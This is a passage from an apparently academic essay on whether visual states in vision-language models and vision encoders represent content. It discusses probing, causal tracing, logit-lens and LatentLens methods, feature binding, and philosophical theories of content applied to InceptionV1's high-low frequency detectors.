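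The larger problem is that a probe can recognise blur from the loss of fine detail without being able to tell a spoon from a fork. Blurring also shouldn't always change the model's answer, because a blurred spoon is still on the table, and if there was never a spoon, "no" is right both before and after. On the benchmark that asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was right about 90% of the time even on the fifth of questions where its predictions changed least. On another benchmark, it made fewer errors on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive (25%). Insensitivity to blur is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored something it needed.

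### Looking for the answer itself

A better test is whether the model's states contain the answer. Liu and colleagues tried this with questions such as which of two pictures shares the artistic style of a third. They averaged the language model's value vectors, which attention draws on, over each picture. They then chose the candidate whose average was closest in direction to the third picture's. On 33.3% of the style questions, this rule was right and the model was wrong. Random guessing would also be right on half of the model's mistakes, or 23% of the questions, so overall accuracy is a more informative comparison, and we can calculate it from their results.

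| Task | Model right | Rule right | Only the rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same artistic style | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Most similar picture | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |
| Matching points on two objects | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% |

The model does barely better than chance on a question about style, even though a simple comparison of its own internal activity could give the answer. For matching points, the same comparison can recover little information that the model leaves unused.

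Studies of depth show a similar gap. In *CueClash* (2026), probes accounted for 86% of the variation in depth using the vectors that the language model receives, but the maps that the models drew lost much of this information. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested probes at the position where the model prepares its answer. On computer-generated scenes, these probes did little better than chance at identifying the closer of two objects. Other probes at the same position predicted the letter of the correct option, with up to 91% accuracy for a Qwen model. A researcher who tried only the first kind of probe would wrongly conclude that the depth information never arrived, when it had instead changed form.

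A model may have the parts of an answer available and still not combine them. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) gave models puzzles that required picking out the right set of items. With eight candidates, probes identified which items belonged to the solution with scores of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly scored only 0.52 to 0.61.

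Liu and colleagues also found the reverse, that some states affect the answer but carry almost no information. Attention uses vectors called keys to set how much weight each position gets, and some of the keys at the image's positions hardly differed from one picture to another. When the team blocked the text from attending to these positions in the last ten layers, the model's score rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in the picture.

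### Influential tokens outside the object

If a model does use a visual token to find the lady with the blue shirt, we might expect that token to lie on the lady. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this with causal tracing. They run a model on a clear picture and on a corrupted one, then restore a single state in the corrupted run to its value in the clear run. Its causal contribution is

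Γ = (s_restored − s_corrupted) / (s_clear − s_corrupted)

where s is the model's score for how well the picture matches the phrase. A Γ of 1 means that restoring this one state recovers everything the corruption took away. The team compared Γ with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For the CLIP model, the correlation over 100 examples was 0.062. For larger models it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

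In the paper's example of the lady, one influential token has a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap with the box of only 0.049. This token could still be right in the middle of the lady, because a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size has an overlap of just 0.05. Several other influential tokens had no overlap with the box, which is stronger evidence.

Even those tokens may carry information about the lady, because after a few layers of attention a token at the wall's position also depends on other patches. The vision transformers that Lepori and colleagues studied stored the positions of objects largely in the background. Causal tracing can locate a token that carries information, but the token's place in the grid does not determine what that information is. Finding out whether it is the colour of the shirt, the layout of the whole scene or something else would require a probe or a swap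 at that position.

By contrast, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that nouns and adjectives in captions, when traced back to the image, depended on a few regions that matched their meanings. The two results are compatible if information from a matching region travels partly through tokens elsewhere.

### What a pretrained encoder adds

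Ge and colleagues test how much a model gets from the whole picture and whether that depends on how the parts are arranged. They measure the model's loss (how badly it predicts the text that goes with an image) when it is given the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey image.

global information = loss(grey) − loss(shuffled)

layout information = loss(shuffled) − loss(real)

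Global information, such as colours and textures, survives the shuffling, while layout information, such as written words, depends on order. The team trained two versions of a small language model. One received image patches after a single multiplication, and the other received the output of SigLIP 2, an encoder already trained on other data. The team compared the two versions on images of documents.

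| | Grey | Shuffled | Real | Global | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| With SigLIP 2 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

With shuffled patches the two models did about equally well, so the encoder's advantage here came from the arrangement of the page. When a model had to supply digits from a document, the real image also raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points without one. The same encoder with random starting weights gave no such advantage in a shorter run, which suggests that the advantage came from earlier training, not the encoder's design. Large public models without a separate encoder do learn to use layout, and score 0.53 to 0.76 on the same documents, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with one.

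Ge and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed, so it produced the same vectors for a given document throughout training. Yet a measure of how much layout information the whole model got from documents rose from 0.10 to 0.70, because the connector and the language model learned to use information the encoder was already supplying.

*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) describes a related possibility. A researcher could bring a corrupted image's vectors closer to those of the clean image, but the model's answers might not improve because the part that processes the vectors stays the same.

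### Which consumer counts?

Philosophers call whatever uses a representation its *consumer*. Harding's Use criterion requires the system to use the information to perform its task, but here "the system" could mean the encoder's later layers, the language model, or the whole model on a particular task. Information about the blue banana's colour may meet the criterion for one of these but not another.

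The encoder's own later layers are the least demanding choice. Nearly every state in an early layer changes something in the next, so if that counts as use, the criterion excludes very little and would also apply to the mere causal relays that worried Ramsey. A stricter version would require the later layers to use the information for the encoder's own task, such as matching pictures with captions. By that standard, an encoder could represent digits before anyone attached a language model to it.

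Most of these researchers have the language model in mind as the consumer, but the boundary between it and the encoder is partly an engineering choice. Brown and Hoang (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained some models with a separate encoder and others with vision-only modules inside the language model's early layers. The two designs performed comparably. In the two encoder-free models that Harwath and colleagues studied, the network's early layers do the encoder's work. It would be odd if a state that detects colour became a representation only because an engineer placed it on one side of a boundary. We can avoid this by treating whatever is downstream of a state as its possible consumer, as Harding does when she cuts a system at a chosen layer.

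*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used swaps to trace two coexisting routes from image to answer, and found that which one dominated depended on the task and the data. As with back-up units, if blocking one route changes nothing, that doesn't show that the language model ignores the information, because the other route may carry it.

If the consumer is the whole model performing a task, the criterion applies to a set of pictures rather than to each one. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study, the models' preferred answer was the visible colour for 58% to 96% of the objects shown in unusual colours. The models therefore use the colour information in this task, although what they have learned about an object's usual colour sometimes overrides it.

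### Should content lapse when a consumer ignores it?

It would be awkward to say that the blue banana's vectors represent blue only when the model acts on them, because the same vectors, caused by the same banana, would then represent blue before one wording of a question but not before another. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues put their questions to three models in eight wordings, and the same answer won under all eight for only 82% of the pictures. If the picture comes first in the prompt, its visual tokens are identical whatever wording follows.

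The language model can also use stored visual states later. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) had a model process a picture and a question, and then asked it for a single visual fact. The model answered all four test questions correctly when it had access to the stored states at the image's positions, and none when that access was blocked. Four questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, found a consistent pattern on synthetic tasks. Cutting off the image lowered accuracy if the model had not yet stated the relevant attribute, and replacing the image's states shifted answers towards the new content.

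A defender of the strict view could reply that the information was in the encoder's vectors all along and became a representation when the language model used it. This reply is more plausible because Ge and colleagues kept the encoder fixed. Early in training, the language model could get little from the layout of a document, so it seems wrong to say that the vectors already represented the digits *for the language model*. It seems right to say this later in training, even though the vectors were the same.

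We can accept that without saying that a visual state gains or loses content with each question. A fuel gauge still represents how much fuel is left when the driver doesn't look at it, because the driver can read it and sometimes does. A gauge whose dial no one can read has no such role. Likewise, a visual state can keep its content for the language model if the model can use the information and does so in other cases. The blue banana's vectors then represent blue correctly even when the model answers "yellow", and the error is in how the model uses them, as with the arm of someone wearing prism glasses.

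It is hard to decide which other cases count as evidence that the language model can use what the encoder carries. Zhang argues that the path from encoder to answer has failed on pictures where changes don't affect the answer, because the same language model responds to changes in other pictures. But a model that responds to a blurred dog may not be using the information it would need about a spoon. The ostrich example raises the same problem. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 68% of the ordinary photographs used to prepare the probes, so it has some working path from the number of objects to its answer. There is much less evidence that it has one from the number of legs, because it could have answered from memory for the normal animals and was almost always wrong about the edited ones.

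Further training on the edited pictures raised the model's accuracy on a subset of them from 11.6% to 65.2%. But that training changed the language model and used versions of the same pictures, so the improvement doesn't show that the original model could use what the image encoder carried. A better test would be to copy the state from which a probe decodes "three" for the ostrich into a run on a photograph of two coins. If the model then counted three coins, the state would carry a number that the language model can use, and its error on the ostrich would be a failure to use that number correctly. If it still counted two, even after swaps at the image's positions, the probe may have found information about legs that this language model can't use.

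## Can words capture what visual states represent?

To train a probe for "three", a researcher must first decide to look for numbers and collect labelled pictures. Other methods need no such decision because they compare the vector at a patch with vectors the language model already uses for words, and return the closest words as a description of the patch.

### From a vector to a word

The oldest of these methods, the *logit lens*, comes from a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. After its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a table of weights to get a score for every piece of text in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to activations from an earlier layer:

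scores = W h

Here h is the activation vector of a visual token and W is the table of output weights. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports that for tokens inside the outline of a plate, the early layers gave nothing informative, but from the middle layers onwards the top words were "plate", "white" and "round".

The logit lens can't tell us where those words came from. As *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out, the encoder and connector may have supplied the meaning, or the language model may have added it. The paper therefore compares visual tokens with *input embeddings*, the vectors with which the language model begins processing each piece of text. The measure is cosine similarity:

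cos(h, e) = h·e / (|h| |e|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a token matches "plate" as it leaves the connector, the language model can't have added the meaning, because it hasn't processed the token yet.

Both methods can return only isolated vocabulary items, many of which are fragments of words. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used words in context instead. They ran 2.99 million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors for the words at eight of its layers. A word's vector depends on the caption, so "bank" has one vector in a caption about a river and another in a caption about money. For each visual token, LatentLens finds the most similar stored vectors and returns the words with their captions. For example, one patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with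 gold clocks".

The team tested 15 models. Six were public, and the team built the other nine by pairing three language models with three encoders and training only the connector. The team gave GPT-5 each picture with the patch outlined and had it judge whether any of the top five words fitted.

| Method | What it compares the visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output weights for vocabulary items | 24% |
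| Input embeddings | Starting vectors for vocabulary items | 32% |
| LatentLens | Vectors for words in captions, from several layers | 68% |

The test was lenient. A token passed if one of its five words was suitable, and a word could count even if it was only loosely related to the patch or named something elsewhere in the picture. The 68% is therefore not the share of tokens whose content the team identified.

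In three of the public models, the rate also fell sharply at some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. After the team rescaled each entry of the vectors using its mean and spread, the hubs disappeared and the rate was roughly 50% to 80% at every layer.

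### When do visual vectors start to resemble language?

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined a CLIP encoder to the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained only the connector. Because the language model was unchanged, they could analyse the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the model's text activations. If a visual token resembles text, a few text features should reconstruct it, and the labels of those features should fit the picture. Both became true around layer 18 of 26.

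This seems to conflict with the LatentLens results, in which most visual tokens were readable from the start. But Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model often resembled text vectors from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, more than text vectors from its input. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with text features from the same layer, so a token that resembled layer-8 text would not have looked like text to them at layer 1. Both results could be right, in which case the layer at which visual tokens "become language" depends partly on which text vectors a researcher uses for comparison.

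It also depends on the model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late alignment in Gemma models but none at any layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Their method, VISTA, trains the connector to produce the alignment. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + average over layers of |SAE(e) − e|²

L_text measures how badly the model predicts the right text, e is a visual token's vector, and SAE(e) is the text autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The second term penalises visual tokens that text features can't reconstruct. With the DINOv2 encoder and Gemma 2 2B, this roughly tripled how often the most active features' labels matched something in the picture.

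The team then edited individual patches. To turn a cat into a dog, for example, they added the text feature for "dog" at the cat's patches and asked the model to describe the picture. A language model scored each of 100 edits from 0 for failure to 2 for a clean change that left the rest of the scene unchanged.

| Encoder and connector training | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
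| DINOv2, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, VISTA | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, VISTA | 0.40 | 0.18 |

VISTA didn't help with CLIP, probably because CLIP's patches don't reliably indicate where objects are. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the box around that object 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP.

### What does a word label prove?

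Suppose one of these methods returns "chair" for a patch of the red chair. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats such words as descriptions of what the model perceives in the patch. There are several other explanations for why the method returns "chair."

The word a method returns for a visual state may be a prediction of the text that comes next. Krojer and colleagues showed a model a picture containing the printed word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which would continue it as "couches" or "couch potato". We should expect this because the logit lens applies the output weights, which the model uses to choose the next piece of text.

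The word may also be only the nearest one available. Suppose a visual token is (3, 4, 12), the vector for "chair" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "red" is (0, 1, 0). The token's length is 13, so its cosine similarity is 3/13 ≈ 0.23 with "chair" and 4/13 ≈ 0.31 with "red". The method returns "red" and then "chair", and both may be correct. But 144/169, or about 85%, of the token's squared length lies in a third direction, perpendicular to both word vectors.

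Every vector has a nearest word, even a vector that means nothing to the model, and that word depends on the list being searched. If no caption mentions a stool, an image patch showing a stool may be labeled "chair". That error would come from the captions, not the model. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may have influenced the results. They didn't test whether the content they found affects the model's answers, so their evidence bears on Harding's Information criterion but not on Use.

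With VISTA, the label may reflect the training target, but it is still informative. The added term rewards tokens that text features can reconstruct, but it doesn't require the "dog" feature to respond to dogs, so a label could still have turned out wrong. The edits are good evidence that, in the DINOv2 version, the "dog" feature at a patch affects whether the model reports a dog there. But researchers trained that version to store visual information in a form that text features can reconstruct. The same edits mostly failed in the ordinary version, so we can't assume that the labels apply there too.

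### Position and colour

Some properties of a patch have no single word near them. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) searched for such properties with independent component analysis, a method that uses no words or labels. It finds directions whose scores are as statistically independent of one another as possible. They applied it to visual tokens from 740 photographs in three models, then examined the 100 tokens with the highest scores in each direction.

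Some directions picked out a kind of object, such as broccoli or zebras. Others picked out tokens near the upper left of the picture, whatever was there. In Qwen3-VL-8B, directions for position became much more common in the deeper layers, while directions for objects became rarer. In the other two models, directions for position were less common, and their number changed little from layer to layer. The evidence for colour is weaker because Kitano and colleagues give only examples, such as two directions that responded to black regions.

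A researcher can still describe these contents in English, using words like "upper left" and "black". But the word-based methods lack a single vocabulary item whose vector lies close to the state that carries the position. A precise outline or shade would be harder to put into words.

The team didn't test whether the models use these directions. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, reports a related experiment with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt that did. They averaged out the objects' identities to get a vector for each position, then added the difference between two of these vectors to the tokens that name an object in the question, such as "red circle". This changed the model's judgement of where the object was in up to 75% to 94% of cases, while random vectors had much weaker effects. The tokens therefore carried the object's position as well as its name.

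### Which concepts are active, and what does the system take to be so?

Even a complete list of accurate words for a visual state would not show how the concepts combine, or whether the system believes or wants what they describe. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes *conceptual interpretability* from *propositional interpretability*. The first aims to find out which concepts a system is using, such as "cat" or "bridge". The second aims to find out what the system takes to be true or wants to be true. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, for example, the system might represent an order to kill people or an order not to. And if it represents that a war has broken out, we still need to know whether it believes this or aims at it.

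In the philosophy of mind, propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and other attitudes to something that can be true or false. Chalmers broadens the term to include attitudes that do not require a mind, so a thermostat can have one to the temperature being 60 degrees. His generalised attitudes also do not require anything like a sentence. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can be true or false, and we can specify its content as a spatial structure or as the set of possible situations in which it would be accurate.

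Visual tokens are more like a picture than a sentence. The photograph of the cat yields a grid of 625 tokens. If each token encodes the colours and surfaces at its position, the grid is accurate when the room is arranged that way. The grid can also be partly accurate, for example right about the chair but wrong about the wall, whereas the sentence "the cat is on the chair" is either true or false. The comparison with a picture is only approximate, because vision transformers also use background patches to store information about objects.

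Pictures are bad at expressing absence. A sentence can state that there is no cat on the couch, but a picture can only show the couch empty or with something else on it. When Kravets and colleagues subtracted the "cat" feature from a cat's patches, the model described a person sitting on the couch. They think the edit left a gap, which the language model filled with something plausible. So the edited patches no longer represented a cat, but they apparently didn't represent an empty couch either.

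### Red square, blue circle

Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. The words "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" fit both. To represent either scene correctly, a system must also carry information about which colour goes with which shape. The problem of how it keeps track of these pairings is known as the *binding problem*.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this information in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their feature code F lists the features present in a scene, and their object code O lists the combinations of features present.

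| Scene | F: red, blue, square, circle | O: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The binding information in a representation Z, beyond what the features already reveal, is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

If the two scenes are equally likely, knowing F leaves one bit of uncertainty about O. A representation that encodes only the four concepts does not reduce that uncertainty.

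The team tested DINOv2 on pictures of 18 objects with six colours and six shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes were present left about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they were combined in the objects. From the single vector that summarises the whole image, the team's best probe recovered 13.9 of those bits, or 42%. From the full set of patch vectors, a probe that could weight some patches more than others recovered 31.0 bits, or 94%. When the picture contained the object being tested for, this probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch of that object.

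A picture-like format makes it easy to show which features belong to the same object, because "red" and "square" go together if they occur at the same place. Averaging over the picture removes that advantage. It also makes changes to small objects harder to detect. If an edit to one object changes M of an image's N tokens, the average over all N changes by only M/N as much as those M tokens do, which is 1/144 as much for an object that covers 4 of 576 tokens.

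Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, using pictures of a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. Classifiers, all using the same encoder, had to name the target's colour and shape correctly in both pictures of a matched pair. A classifier given an average or summary of the image succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, when chance was 2.8%. One that learned which patches to weight succeeded 93.5% of the time, and one given the target's location succeeded 99.3%. For questions about ordinary photographs, the corresponding figures were about 4%, 17% and 33%.

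Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a model uses this information, but other researchers have studied how multimodal models bind features. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that some attention heads find an object's position and others use that position to retrieve its features. This process can fail. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for a target, its misdirected attention went mainly to objects that shared the target's colour or shape. The paper attributes this to interference between overlapping codes, such as those for a red square and a red circle.

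### Which patches belong together?

A large object covers many patches, so a system must also group those patches together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2 and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in missing parts of images. This suggests that the ability to group patches depends on how an encoder is trained, not just on the transformer design.

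To test whether DINOv2 uses the grouping information, the team shuffled the part of each patch's vector that the probe relied on. The model's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and its training loss rose. When they instead replaced that part with its average across each object's patches, the score rose to 37.0%. They caution that the probe may not separate grouping information cleanly from other information. Harding made the same objection to erasing properties.

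It isn't clear that "same object" is the right label for what the probe found. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of grouping two patches of the same object falls with the distance d between them:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On one set of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. On another set, the probe grouped patches correctly 97.5% of the time for the smallest objects but 61.6% of the time for the largest. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, than objects of different kinds. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a picture of several red cars. The middle layers distinguished the cars, but the later layers increasingly treated them as one.

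The description "nearby, or of the same kind" would therefore predict the probe's behaviour better than "the same object". But Singal also compared the probe with a simple rule that groups patches with similar vectors. Confusion between objects of the same kind was about twice as large for the probe as for the rule, so the probe was not just measuring similarity.

The patches of one object can also carry information about other objects. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) could identify one object in a photograph from another object's tokens with accuracy far above chance. If a patch of a chair yields the word "cat", it may be carrying information about a cat elsewhere in the photograph.

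### More than one interpretation may fit

Suppose a model sees the red square and the blue circle and answers that the square is blue. We could say that it takes the square to be blue, or that it takes the square to be red but retrieved the wrong colour when it answered. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a general version of this problem for Chalmers. It draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit all the evidence about a person equally well. If the same is true of AI systems, a log of what a system believes would partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote it.

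Davidson considered only behaviour, but researchers who study networks have more evidence. For example, swapping the state at the square's position into a run on another picture could show whether that state carried "red". Chalmers explicitly allows this kind of internal evidence, along with facts about the system's history and environment.

Interventions won't rule out every rival interpretation of a visual state. "There is a red square on the left" and "the left of the image contains a red, square region" predict the same result for every swap, just as brightness and paint did in the small network that compared pairs. Some interpretations are still better than others. If every interpretation that survives the tests pairs red with the square, researchers can claim that the state represents that pairing, even if they disagree about whether the square is a thing or a region.

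### The component or the whole system?

Chalmers treats patterns of activity as representations, but beliefs and goals belong to the system. What the patterns represent can differ from what the system believes. The blue banana's visual tokens could be accurate even though the model's answer was wrong. A model can also answer "yellow" from memory when its visual tokens misrepresent a yellow banana. A system does not have to accept everything that its visual tokens represent, either. A model looking at a painting of a unicorn may have accurate visual tokens without believing that unicorns exist.

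So it makes sense to call a component accurate or inaccurate, and to say that the system takes something to be true when it relies on that component in the right way. But the component must be large enough to carry the content. One token may carry "red" and "square" together, but none of these experiments shows that a single token carries "a red square to the left of a blue circle". A group of tokens more plausibly carries that content.

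Whether the system can use the group depends on how later stages read it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier that received information from the same patch vectors. Only the kind that could select patches found the target reliably. A system that could only average its tokens would have accurate information about the square in its patches but could not use it. Multimodal language models can select among visual tokens through attention, so this problem is less severe for them.

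A model's answers about a scene are not always consistent. If it takes the square to be left of the circle, it should also take the circle to be right of the square. In tests Paperno reports, LLaVA correctly answered 89.2% of questions about left and right in photographs, but passed only 81.5% of checks that paired each question with its reverse. Chalmers compares such unstable answers to "in-between believing" in people, who sometimes neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to. When a model's answers about a picture are inconsistent, its visual tokens could still accurately represent where both objects are, even though there is no definite answer to how the model as a whole takes them to be arranged.

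## Does a detector represent an image pattern or a thing in the world?

Even when researchers know what makes a component respond and what later layers do with its response, the two kinds of evidence can suggest different labels. This happens with fifteen units in InceptionV1, in the layer just before the one that contains the curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) names them after what makes them respond. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies from place to place. A bird's feathers in sharp focus have a high frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. Each unit responds where a high-frequency region meets a low-frequency region at a particular angle, and together the fifteen cover every angle.

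### Fine texture on one side, smooth on the other

The researchers worked out from the weights how the network computes this. Most of each unit's strong connections come from two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth areas, whatever their orientation. For a unit that prefers fine texture on the left, a simplified version of the calculation is

a = (F_left − S_left) + (S_right − F_right)

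where F and S are the activities of the fine-texture and smooth groups on each side. If the left side is all feathers and the right side all blur, F_left and S_right are 1, the other two are 0, and a is 2. If both sides are feathers, the terms cancel and a is 0.

In photographs, the units often fire at the edge of an object in focus against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head. But they also fire where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and on watermark text. The researchers therefore distinguish them from boundary detectors.

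Their main role in the next layer, however, is to support boundary detectors. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. One of these eight also receives input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, so a change of frequency is one of several signs that an object has ended. The fifteen detectors also feed units that respond to bumps, curves and textures. These findings come from reading the weights, which shows what the detectors can influence but not how much the network's answers depend on them.

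The inputs that activate the units suggest that they represent a change of frequency in the image, but the way later units use them suggests that they represent the edge of an object. An intermediate possibility is that they represent the edge of a surface. Which responses count as mistakes depends on which of these three interpretations is right.

| Where the unit fires | Change of frequency | Edge of a surface | Edge of an object |
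|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird's head against a blurred background | correct | correct | correct |
| MP3 player's metal beside its screen | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Watermark over a photograph | correct | mistaken | mistaken |

### Information and the disjunction problem

The philosopher Fred Dretske based content on information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains that, on his account, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given some background conditions. A unit that sometimes fires at watermarks therefore does not carry the information that an object ends here. At most, it carries the information that an object ends here, two materials meet, or there is a watermark.

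That longer description is true every time the unit fires, so if it describes what the unit represents, the unit is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem, which the cat unit also raised. A theory based only on causes or information can always count the cause of an apparent error as one more thing the state represents.

Dretske's solution was to consider only what the state carried information about while the system was learning. If anything else activates it later, that activation is an error. Critics objected that nobody can say when an animal's learning period ends. This is less of a problem for a network, because its developers stop changing the weights at a definite time. But the researchers found the MP3 player and the watermark among InceptionV1's training images, so "edge of an object" is inaccurate even for the learning period. "Change of frequency" fits better, though perhaps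 not perfectly, since the fine-texture group also seems to respond slightly to bright greens and magentas.

Other philosophers say a state carries information about something if it merely makes that thing more probable. By this looser standard, the units carry information about all three candidates, like the brain cell in Baker and colleagues' example.

### Which cause depends on which?

Jerry Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to learning. On a dark night, a horse may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make people think "cow". If cows lost that effect, horses would lose it too, but cows would keep it even if horses lost it. According to Fodor's theory of *asymmetric dependence*, the thought is about cows because the horses' effect depends on the cows' effect in this one-sided way.

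We can apply the same test to a high-low frequency detector. If researchers changed its weights so that it no longer responded to changes of frequency, it would no longer respond to the hummingbird's outline. But if every camera kept the background in focus, many outlines would no longer activate the unit, while watermarks still would. The response to outlines depends on the response to changes of frequency, and not the other way round, so on Fodor's theory the unit represents a change of frequency. Fodor meant dependence among present causal laws, which excludes the fact that the network might never have acquired the unit if such changes hadn't helped it find objects.

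The test may also have the unwanted result that the unit represents the activity of the two groups of earlier units, since it responds to changes of frequency only because it responds to them. Fodor answered this kind of regress by arguing that cows can cause the thought "cow" through an open-ended variety of light patterns, so the link between cows and the thought doesn't depend on any particular pattern. That answer is less convincing for a unit in an early layer, because its weights determine exactly which patterns activate it.

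### Toads, flies and pellets

Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, rely on what a state is for. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines a trait's function, as most of these theories do, as the effect that explains why selection recently favoured traits of that type. Hearts make noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. A state can then be mistaken by failing to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

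These theories still differ over the cells that make a toad strike at prey, a case much like the frog's. Karen Neander holds that the cells represent something small, dark and moving, because selection favoured toads whose cells responded to those features. Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives a different result. According to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Shea argues that frogs kept the habit of snapping at little black flying things because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so the frog's task is to catch flies or food.

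Suppose someone flicks a black pellet past the animal, and it strikes. On Neander's view, the cells represent the pellet correctly, even though eating it does the animal no good. On Shea's view, the strike fails at its task because it doesn't get the animal food, and a state that guides the strike by representing food is mistaken. Neander and Shea agree about the history but want content to explain different things. Neander wants to explain how the visual system processes what it receives, and a fly's nutritional value has no effect on the eye. Shea wants to explain why the behaviour succeeds when it does, which depends on whether the animal gets food.

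Fodor thought that the history could not settle such cases. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents his complaint as being that if all flies, and nothing else, are small, dark, flying things, then catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things seem to be the same biological function. Egan uses this kind of indeterminacy to argue for her deflationary view.

### What were the frequency detectors selected for?

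Neander's theory could yield "edge of an object" or "edge of a surface", even though changes of frequency drive the units. Unlike the nutritional value of a fly, the edge of an object affects the input. The camera focuses on the hummingbird and not on the leaves behind it, so the bird's outline causes the change of frequency in the photograph. Neander also has a rule for such chains of causes. Roughly, if selection favoured responding to one thing *by* responding to another, the state represents the first. The units could therefore represent edges if training favoured responding to changes of frequency as a way of responding to edges.

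In Ruth Millikan's version, a state represents whatever has to be the case for its consumer, the system that uses it, to do its job in the way that selection favoured. The toad's state therefore represents that food is present. If the consumer of the frequency detectors is a unit in the next layer that detects the edges of objects, the detectors represent such edges. But they also feed units that respond to textures, and those may work properly when the detectors fire at a watermark. The same firing could then be wrong for the edge unit and right for the texture units.

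This approach also assumes that the consumers already have functions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* argues that teleosemantics explains what states represent within an organised system, but not how the system becomes organised. In InceptionV1, the detectors and their consumers developed together from random weights, so early in training the consumers had no settled function for the detectors to serve.

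On Shea's theory, what the units represent depends on what explains the network's success at its training task, which was to sort photographs into categories. If the units helped because they showed where objects ended, "edge of an object" is a good candidate. But suppose photographs in one category often had watermarks. Responding to watermarks would then help too, and it would be hard to call those responses mistakes. What the units represent therefore depends on facts about the training images that we can't learn from drawings or tuning curves.

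### Matching the structure of edges

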